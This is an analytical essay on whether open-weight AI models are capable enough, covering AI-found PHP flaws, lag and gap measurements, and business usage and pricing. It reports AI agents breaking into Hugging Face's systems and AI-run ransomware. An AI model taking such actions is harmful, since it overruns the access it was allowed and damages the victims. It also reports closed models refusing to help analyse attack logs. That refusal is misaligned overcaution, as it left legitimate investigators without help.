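In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An outsider could have used the flaws to take control of a web server without a password. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Weeks later, Google's security company Wiz independently found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Argon.

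The PHP flaws are an example of how a competitive standard works. They had been there all along, but websites became unsafe once somebody could find them, even though the websites themselves hadn't changed. Two teams with good models found the same flaws within weeks of each other, and Calif used only models that anyone could buy, so attackers with similar models could probably have found them too.

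Word leaked before the planned announcement. European and British authorities advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline, and many did so before a fix was ready. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), the first attempted attacks came four days before the fixes, and mass activity followed soon after them.

It is less clear how much damage the attackers did. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the security firm WatchTowr saw attempts but did not establish how many organisations had fallen victim. The security researcher James Pavur doubted that AI now allowed just anyone to hack any website with a few prompts, and *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (2026) explains why he tested this. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether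 the industry had overreacted. The episode is therefore strong evidence that current models help experts find serious flaws, but weak evidence that AI has already given ordinary criminals an advantage over defenders.

Most website owners needed someone else to find the flaws first and then had to install the fix, neither of which required them to have a frontier model. Sandle (2026) argues in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox* that what happens after a discovery is increasingly the harder problem, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, also acknowledges that reports of flaws protect nobody until someone has tested and installed a repair. Calif thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

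A competitive standard therefore applies mainly to whoever has to find the flaw first. A few well-equipped teams can find flaws in widely used software before attackers do, and a company with a modest open model benefits from their work. But no outside team is checking the software a company wrote for itself, so the company's own model may have to match the attackers'.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes how OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start by releasing its models' cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusts, beginning in 2026. Other companies have since released open models whose cyber capabilities are only a few months behind, and anyone can use those, including attackers. The defenders' advantage lasts about as long as that lag, so they have to find and fix the flaws in their systems before it ends.

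### When the best model refuses

A defender can only use the model it has access to. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the attack from its logs and first tried using closed frontier models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

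Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that the model analysed more than 17,000 log entries. The work took hours instead of days, and neither the attackers' data nor the passwords and keys it mentioned left the company's systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company found no sign that the attackers had tampered with its public models or datasets.

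GLM-5.2 was more useful for reading the traces of the attack than a stronger model that refused to do it. Capability is only one of the things that make a model good enough, and an open model's users do not depend on a developer's permission. But reading the traces of an attack is easier than preventing it, and the investigation doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have kept out the agents that got in.

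Closed developers can also make exceptions. Brockman advises companies to apply in advance for OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which offers a model for authorised defensive work such as analysing malicious software. An approved company might not need an open model in an emergency, as long as OpenAI keeps the service running and the company is willing to send OpenAI the data.

### Capable enough to do harm

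"Sufficiently capable" can also mean capable enough to do harm. This is another absolute standard. An open model that can help someone break into a particular system today can still do so after a far more capable model appears. Today's open models may be far weaker than a superintelligence would be, but that is no reason to think them harmless.

An open model may be good enough even if it is well below the frontier. Raffel mentions an AI worm, a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer, which apparently runs on a rather mediocre local model with sophisticated scaffolding. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out entirely on its own. Fortune adds that a later version of the same ransomware targeted the trained AI models on companies' networks, which are expensive to replace.

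The same open model can be good enough to attack a network but not to defend it, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Someone can therefore consistently think that an open model is too weak for most security teams and too dangerous to release.

Better models can still reduce the harm by making the targets harder to attack. A model that could exploit the PHP flaws cannot use them against a patched server. Brockman asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless on their own, and repaired them over the next hour. He expects future models to write much more secure code and prove mathematically that programs are safe. If he is right, attackers will need more capable models than they do now.

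That protection covers only systems someone repairs. A government deciding whether to allow the release of an open model has to consider the targets as they are, including the many servers that run old software. It also has to decide before the release, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

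## How the height of the ceiling affects the gap between open and closed models

By a relative or competitive standard, whether an open model is good enough depends on how far it trails the best closed ones. People measure that distance as a lag, which is how much later open models reach a given score, or as a gap, which is the difference in capability between the best open and best closed models on one date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives both for June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by then, so the gap was 9 points.

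A ceiling on capability changes how much open models' lag behind closed ones matters, even if the lag stays the same. An open model three months behind the best closed model is nearly as good when progress has almost stopped, but the same three months can mean a large difference in capability when progress is accelerating.

### Six measurements of the lag

Researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Raschka takes the best open model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its own capability index for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaged the results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much later open models can do tasks of a given length.

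CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them non-public, in five fields. Two other measurements cover only cybersecurity. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an Epoch AI index.

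| Source | Date | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | 31 points |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (likely range 7 to 11) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | – |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | – |
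| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | 460 points |

The points come from three different scales, so they aren't directly comparable. All the lags fit Bengio and colleagues' looser estimate from February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead.

### Why the measurements differ

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the day of the measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. No better open model followed, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so figures from release day tend to understate it. Release-day figures also vary widely. Raschka counts 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

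The gap jumps too, but when a better closed model appears. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index, about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was almost 8 points ahead of Kimi. Mozilla reported that the gap on this index was 5 points by September 1. An average over several months is more informative than any one of these figures.

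Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

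The largest differences between estimates of the gap come from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

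This was not unique to DeepSeek. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, intentionally or not. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks the leading American companies have a better sense of which capabilities matter, and that public benchmarks are easier to train for.

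Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's scores. Faulty installation probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The lags of three or four months on indexes therefore probably understate how far open models trail on unfamiliar work.

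### Skills in which open models are further behind

The lag also varies by skill. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then had it attack a simulated corporate network, a job that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Both lags were shorter than most of those AISI measured in 2025, which ranged from 6 to 10 months.

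Models with similar general scores can differ greatly in a specific skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on computer tasks, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind at hacking. In the simulated network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models ran code of their choosing in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the lead available to ordinary customers would have been smaller.

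The next leading open model, GLM-5.3, did better on some cyber tests. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws. It trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. On Barry's index, which combines several cyber tests, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind.

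The lag may be just as long in fields unrelated to security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone running a model at home therefore faces a longer lag than a company that can rent a data centre.

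### Lag and gap under three kinds of growth

Let F(t) be the score of the best closed model at time t. If open models repeat the frontier's progress after a fixed lag L, then

gap = F(t) − F(t − L)

For December 3, 2026, with Raschka's lag of 93 days, that is 368 − 337 = 31 points.

Suppose the lag stays at exactly three months. With steady growth, the frontier gains another 31 points every three months. With growth towards a ceiling, each three-month gain is half the previous one, so scores approach 399 but never pass it. With exponential growth, the frontier rises by about 9.2% every three months (368 ÷ 337 ≈ 1.092). The table gives the closed score, the open score and the gap.

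| | Steady growth | Growth towards a ceiling of 399 | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 368 − 337 = 31 | 368 − 337 = 31 | 368 − 337 = 31 |
| One year later | 492 − 461 = 31 | 397.1 − 395.1 = 1.9 | 523 − 479 = 44 |
| Two years later | 616 − 585 = 31 | 398.9 − 398.8 = 0.1 | 744 − 681 = 63 |

Open models remain three months behind in every column. Near the ceiling, this lag makes almost no difference to their users. With exponential growth, the capability gap doubles in about two years, even though open developers are copying as fast as ever.

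The figures in the exponential column depend on where the scale starts. If Artificial Analysis subtracted 300 points from every score, the frontier would stand at 68 and the best open model at 37. The gap would still be 31 points, but growth at a constant percentage would widen it to about 350 points within a year. Globaia, an organisation that charts global trends, similarly notes that only the distance between two models is meaningful on Epoch's index.

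Task length is a better example because it has a natural zero. Mozilla estimates that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models complete 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling before open models catch up, so their time horizons are 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model at that lag would manage about 7. After another doubling, the horizons would be 24 and 14 hours, and the gap would grow from about 5 hours to 10. These are task lengths at which a model succeeds only half the time, so Mozilla is too generous in concluding that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks of under eight hours.

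The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar pattern in hacking. Lyptus Research found that time horizons there had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models lagged closed ones by about the same amount, so closed models could do tasks about twice as long. But GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon more than tripled, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, when the researchers let it use five times as many tokens. More computing may therefore sometimes matter more than the lag.

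### What a gap means for a particular task

On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. If the open model solves a task half the time, the closed model would solve it about 93% of the time. If the open model solves it 99% of the time, the closed model would solve it about 99.9% of the time. A company with only easy tasks might therefore never notice the gap, even though it would determine which model a research laboratory chose.

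If both models then gained points at the same steady rate, the gap would stay at 460 points. But today's difficult tasks would become easy for both, and the closed model's advantage would move to harder ones.

### Why a widening gap does not rule out a ceiling

On an S-curve, the gap grows before it shrinks. In the earlier example of a technology that at first doubles every year and has a ceiling of 1,000, followers one year behind would trail by about 15 points after five years, 167 after ten and 28 after fifteen. An observer in year ten would have seen the gap widen every year, although it was about to shrink. A widening gap between open and closed models therefore doesn't prove that AI is far from its ceiling.

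The lag is harder to measure near a ceiling, because a small error in the score changes the estimated lag by a lot. In the ceiling column of the table, the open model scores 395.1 after one year. If a test scored it one point too low, its apparent lag would rise from three months to four, and if the score were one point too high, the lag would fall to 1.7 months. With steady growth, the same error would change the lag by only three days. If estimates of the lag swing widely while the gap in scores stays small, the frontier or the test might be levelling off.

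### Whether models will become interchangeable

Many people expect AI models to become a commodity, meaning that buyers will see little difference between one developer's model and another's. Mowshowitz thinks this expectation often rests on the mistaken idea that models are getting ever closer to some ideal level of intelligence. If that were right, more intelligence would eventually be impossible or useless, and every developer would end up selling nearly the same thing. The ceiling column of the table shows the case where more intelligence is impossible. If intelligence has no nearby limit, developers who are behind can keep pace with the leaders indefinitely without their products becoming alike.

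Mowshowitz's objection is strong against the claim that all models will become equally useful, but weak against the claim that many jobs will stop requiring the best model, because any job with an absolute standard can reach that point whether or not capability has a ceiling.

Others expect copying to close the gap between open and closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading laboratory makes an advance, then others work out how and catch up. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the era of agents, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, which would put it at roughly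 17 months in the first.

Three eras are too few to establish a trend. These figures also measure how long open models take to match the model that opened an era, and by then the leading models have improved. Kimi K2.6, for example, had passed Opus 4.5 by this measure while it was still about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index. Cloutier and colleagues also chose the benchmarks for each era themselves. They say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined measure.

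Faster copying narrows the gap only if the frontier doesn't speed up by as much. Raschka's dates suggest that it recently sped up. Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score of 323 on June 9, and Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's 337 on September 1, so the frontier gained about 14 points in 84 days. It gained about 31 in the next 93 days, roughly twice the pace. Open developers would have had to halve their lag just to keep the gap from growing. This estimate is rough because it uses only three releases, and a model that first reached a score may also have exceeded it.

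A common way of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of how open models keep up, but that it matters less now that models learn more from their own attempts. It may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation. Anthropic's safeguards block many requests for attacks, so a developer distilling its models would collect few examples of attacks. But Moonshot might have trained its model less for hacking, and the test results don't show which explanation is right.

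Copying alone also can't put open models ahead of closed ones. Lambert thinks they could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs, and considers this possible but increasingly unlikely. In February 2026, he expected open models to remain six to nine months behind.

Lambert was surprised that they had stayed so close when the top American companies had far more money and computing power. One explanation he considers is that performance rises only with the logarithm of compute, so a company with ten times a rival's compute stays the same distance ahead however much both spend. The gap would then stay constant even if capability had no ceiling.

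A narrower gap might slow progress at the frontier. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over the period it covers. In its economic model, this narrowing raises the share of the market not held by closed models from 19% to 39% and makes a closed model lose its value about twice as fast. Closed developers would then earn a smaller share of the benefit their advances bring to society, which could discourage them from investing. Nobody has yet observed such a slowdown.

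### How self-improvement could widen a short lead

Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. If capability grows exponentially, the rival always has the same fraction of the leader's capability, but that fraction falls if growth is faster than exponential.

One growth pattern Ord analyses is a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. In the simplest version, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until that date. With 12 months left, a follower three months behind has 12/15, or 80%, of the leader's capability. The follower has half with three months left and a quarter with one month left.

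Real growth would have to slow before that date. If it ended at a ceiling, a follower on the same path would reach the ceiling three months after the leader, and the gap would close again. But three months might be long enough for the leader to gain a lasting advantage in money or power. Under a competitive standard, the height of the ceiling may then matter less than what happens before models reach it.

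### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Published figures for the lag leave out models that companies haven't released, as both Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that Claude Fable's release came 114 days after training ended, if Anthropic finished the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable's release, which would be 289 days after that training ended. A fair comparison would also subtract the time Amazon spent preparing Ergo for release.

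If closed companies held back their models for longer, the public lag would shrink even though open developers had made no progress. The true lag might grow, because open developers cannot distil models they cannot use. This would matter especially if a company used its unreleased models to build their successors.

Controls on the export of advanced chips could lengthen the lag, since the open models closest to the frontier are Chinese. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. Without the Chinese models, Ergo would be the best open model in Raschka's comparison, and the lag would rise from 93 days to 177 and the gap from 31 points to 45. Tighter chip controls would not remove models that people have already downloaded, so the change would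 be more gradual.

Open developers may also stop releasing their best models, or governments may forbid it. Axios reported in August that Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. Restrictions like these would give defenders more time before anyone could download a model with dangerous skills, but they would also leave people who depend on open models further behind.

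### The forecast that the lag would end on December 3, 2026

In *Prediction* (2026), Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, tested the idea that open models were about to catch up. Their lag behind closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin drew a straight line through the data and extended it until it reached zero, around December 3.

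Dborin did not trust the result. The same analysis of 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, which barely changed over the whole period. Open models had cut their lag in coding from 15 months to one or two, but on most other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. The same data could therefore support either a forecast of parity by Christmas or the view that the lag might be growing.

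On December 3, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind closed models. This is not an exact test of the forecast, because he used the Progress Index and Dborin's chart uses the Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index combines current benchmarks, which its makers change from time to time, while the Progress Index puts models from different years on "one scale that stays consistent over time", according to Artificial Analysis. Nobody can simply extend Dborin's chart, because version 5 of the Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models, as Globaia explains. Still, a three-month lag on a closely related index is strong evidence that the forecast failed.

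The lag was also unlikely to shrink in a straight line. Extended beyond December 3, that line would have put open models ahead by a growing margin, which they could not achieve by copying. If the catch-up time halved with every era, as Cloutier and colleagues suggest, it would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

Mozilla estimates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would close the gap of 0.8 of a doubling in about eleven months and catch up around August 2027. That forecast would need both trends to hold for almost a year, and it would be no more reliable than Dborin's.

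## What users do when better models appear

According to premise 3, a far better system would make today's models look inadequate. If so, something similar should already have happened to earlier models. GPT-4 led the field in 2023, and much better models now exist. How people have treated GPT-4 and its successors is a small-scale test of the premise, although no step so far compares with a jump to superintelligence.

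### GPT-4 as a museum piece

*Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) reports that in March 2024, when GPT-4 was still OpenAI's latest model, Altman told an interviewer that it "kind of sucks" relative to where the company needed to get. According to Quartz, he expected people to look back on GPT-4 fairly soon the way they already looked back on GPT-3. When asked in a public question session in October 2025 whether OpenAI would ever release the weights of old models such as GPT-4, Altman said it might someday, as "museum artifacts". He called GPT-4 big and not that good, and thought OpenAI could probably build a tiny model that outperformed it.

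Altman has a reason to disparage the last model because he sells the next one. But his forecast about GPT-4 was right, so his similar reply in 2026 to the user who wanted nothing better than Sol deserves some weight.

But the way GPT-4 became obsolete only partly supports premise 3. Quartz reports that in 2024 Altman already found ChatGPT rarely useful for complicated problems with many steps, so that weakness was noticeable without a successor. GPT-4 was often useful for brainstorming and would be just as useful for it today, but it is now a poor choice because a smaller model can do the same work for less money.

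### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people don't look for a better model even when they have access to one. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. On a typical day, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users did so, according to Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025). After OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose a model for the user, the shares using a reasoning model rose to 24% of Plus subscribers and 7% of free users. The router probably accounts for much of the rise.

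OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after users complained about the new model's tone and the router. The company had assumed that almost everyone would welcome an upgrade, and Altman admitted that it had "screwed some things up", according to Platformer. Two months later, so many people asked about GPT-4o in the October question session that Altman skipped some of their questions. When one person asked him to admit that the new model was inferior, he agreed that it was for that person's purposes but thought it was better for most users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026. Users were still campaigning for its return in March, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'* (2026).

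These users did not find GPT-4o inadequate compared with its successors. They seem to have cared more about its personality than its capability, so their loyalty is weak evidence that it was adequate for harder work. People can also be attached to a model that does harm. Altman said GPT-4o could make things worse for people in a fragile psychiatric state.

OpenAI could take GPT-4o away because it was a closed model. A user who is satisfied with a downloaded open model can keep using it for as long as they have a machine to run it.

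### What businesses pay for

Businesses have less reason than individual users to be attached to older models, but they still made little use of Claude Fable 5 in its first month, when it was the most capable model on the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (August 2026) draws on spending records from companies that use Ramp's corporate payment software. It reports that Fable made up only 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its revenue from these customers. Ramp thinks Fable's true share was even lower because the sample leans towards technology companies.

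Ramp concludes that Fable reached the limit of what businesses will pay for performance. The US government had also held up the model's release, so price was not the only obstacle.

Ramp's breakdown for July, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that version 4 models still took 47.9% of spending on Anthropic, while version 5 models took 15.1%. The breakdown leaves the rest unassigned. Opus 5 was on sale for only the last week of the month, which lowered the version 5 share. But most Opus customers had evidently moved on from Opus 4.5, which took 0.7% of spending, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8.

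Users soon moved again, and by late August businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times report. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in less than a quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6.

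Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September, reported that the share of tokens going to Opus, Fable and Sol had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August, though it was still higher than at the start of July. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. The growth in volume came mainly from mid-priced closed models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used the platforms that serve open models, and that figure overstates open models' reach because the platforms also sell access to closed ones.

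Spending per employee among the heaviest spenders fell by almost 10% in August, perhaps because engineers were on holiday. But *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending on Ramp reached a new peak in October.

Businesses often settle for less than the best model, but many of the cheaper models they choose are themselves new. Their willingness to use a weaker model therefore gives little reason to expect last year's models to keep selling.

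### What developers choose on OpenRouter

OpenRouter provides better evidence about the use of open models, because its customers can switch between models easily. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) summarises a study by Nagle and Yue of OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models averaged $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving work to open models could be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy.

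Taboga thinks customers were probably paying for something other than the last tenth of performance, although they may have cared a great deal about it. A company may have set up its tools and permissions around one model, and it may want a supplier it can hold liable. Customers can therefore reject an open model even when it is capable enough.

Taboga's own estimates show how much the market had changed by the following summer.

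| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, traffic to these four companies' closed models almost tripled but accounted for only 17% of total growth. Most of the rest went to open models, and some went to other companies' closed models. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in August, the first time an open model had led OpenRouter in requests.

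Tunguz, a venture investor, calculates that about 84% of the tokens used between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one on OpenRouter's list. In one week of August, the six models with 80% of the volume averaged about 77% of the frontier's score and cost a fortieth as much as Fable 5. Tunguz expects that once a model can do a valuable job, users will keep giving it that work.

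OpenRouter's totals are consistent with that, since traffic to the big four's closed models grew even as their share of all traffic fell sharply. But totals can't show whether any particular job stayed on the same model, and some jobs do move. The startup Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter in late May 2026 from about 11% of the tokens. Its customers paid roughly six times as much per token as everyone else, presumably for work where they thought the difference in quality mattered.

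Both data sets miss the case that matters most for open models, which is a company that downloads a model, runs it on its own machines and never replaces it. Such a company generates no traffic on OpenRouter and no token purchases on Ramp. These companies may be common, but neither data set can be used to count them.

Mozilla and the research company SlashData asked 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models. Weak performance was one of the least common complaints among them. 17% chose "model performance is not good enough", while 27% chose the cost of infrastructure or computing and 26% chose security, privacy or compliance. However, Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and people whose work clearly needs a frontier model may never have tried an open one.

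### The same work gets cheaper while the best gets dearer

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) help explain why buyers hesitate over the best model. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. They calculated the cost of the whole test because a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them. They then estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time.

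The cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

Raffel's argument about the 747 can be illustrated with a company that pays $100 for a batch of work. If the company keeps the same standard of quality and the price falls fivefold a year, it will pay $4 for the same batch two years later. If it always uses the best model and the cost triples each year, it will pay $900. To justify that price, the best model would have to be worth 225 times as much to the company as the adequate one. It might be for research on a new drug, but that's hard to imagine for a routine letter.

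The example uses the slower end of both ranges, and a benchmark is only a rough stand-in for a company's work. The estimates for programming are especially uncertain, because they rest on 21 price observations.

### The best buy at each budget

In November 2025, open models offered the best value on GPQA-Diamond at low and middle prices, while closed models had the highest scores. By the end of October 2026, an open model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets, down from 41% at the end of June, according to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026).

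Village sells data tools, and its article is partly an advertisement for them, but Village does explain its method. It estimates each model's capability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from the bills of evaluators who ran it through hosted services. It then takes 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task, and finds the most capable model within each budget. The budgets rise by equal percentages, so the range from 1% to 3% of GPT-5's cost counts as much as the range from 100% to 300%.

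The result changes if Village widens that range to between 0.3% and 1,000%. Open models then win 16% of budgets, because tiny open models are the best buy at the lowest budgets. Narrowing the range, or leaving out models with few test results, does not change the pattern.

Three features of the method make 3% sound worse for open models than it is. An open model gets no credit at a budget where it is even one point behind. The method weights every budget equally, however few people spend that amount. The costs come from hosted services, although some companies can run an open model more cheaply on their own hardware.

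The figure has also ranged from 6% to 52% at quarter-ends since early 2024, usually jumping when DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model and dropping when closed developers responded. Two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, caused most of the latest fall. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo came out after Village took its measurements, so the figure may already have changed.

The fall changes little for someone who chose DeepSeek V4 Flash in June because it did a job well enough. A better model is now available for the same money, which matters to a new buyer but gives an existing user only a modest reason to switch.

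### A billion-dollar workload after ten years

The fall in prices would continue for some time even if the frontier stopped advancing. To get their fourfold yearly fall in computing costs, Genewein and colleagues leave out any growth in spending and multiply only two trends, better hardware (a factor of 1.5 a year) and more efficient algorithms (a factor of 3). The product is 4.5, which they round down to 4. After n years, work that needs $1 billion of compute today costs

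$1 billion ÷ 4ⁿ

The table compares their projection with what would happen if only one of the two trends continued.

| Years from now | Hardware improves alone (1.5 a year) | Algorithms improve alone (3 a year) | Genewein and colleagues' projection (4 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $88 million | $1.4 million | $244,000 |
| 8 | $39 million | $152,000 | $15,300 |
| 10 | $17 million | $16,900 | $954 |

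The effect is proportionally the same for a smaller user. A hospital that now needs $10,000 worth of computing a year to draft its letters would need $2.44 worth six years from now.

Ten years is a long time to extend these trends. The factor of 3 for algorithms comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for open models, which covers only 19 months. They also found that prices fell fastest for the newest abilities. The price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The abilities a fixed workload needs become less new over time, so its price may fall more slowly each year. If the price fell only 1.7-fold a year, the billion-dollar workload would still cost about $5 million after ten years.

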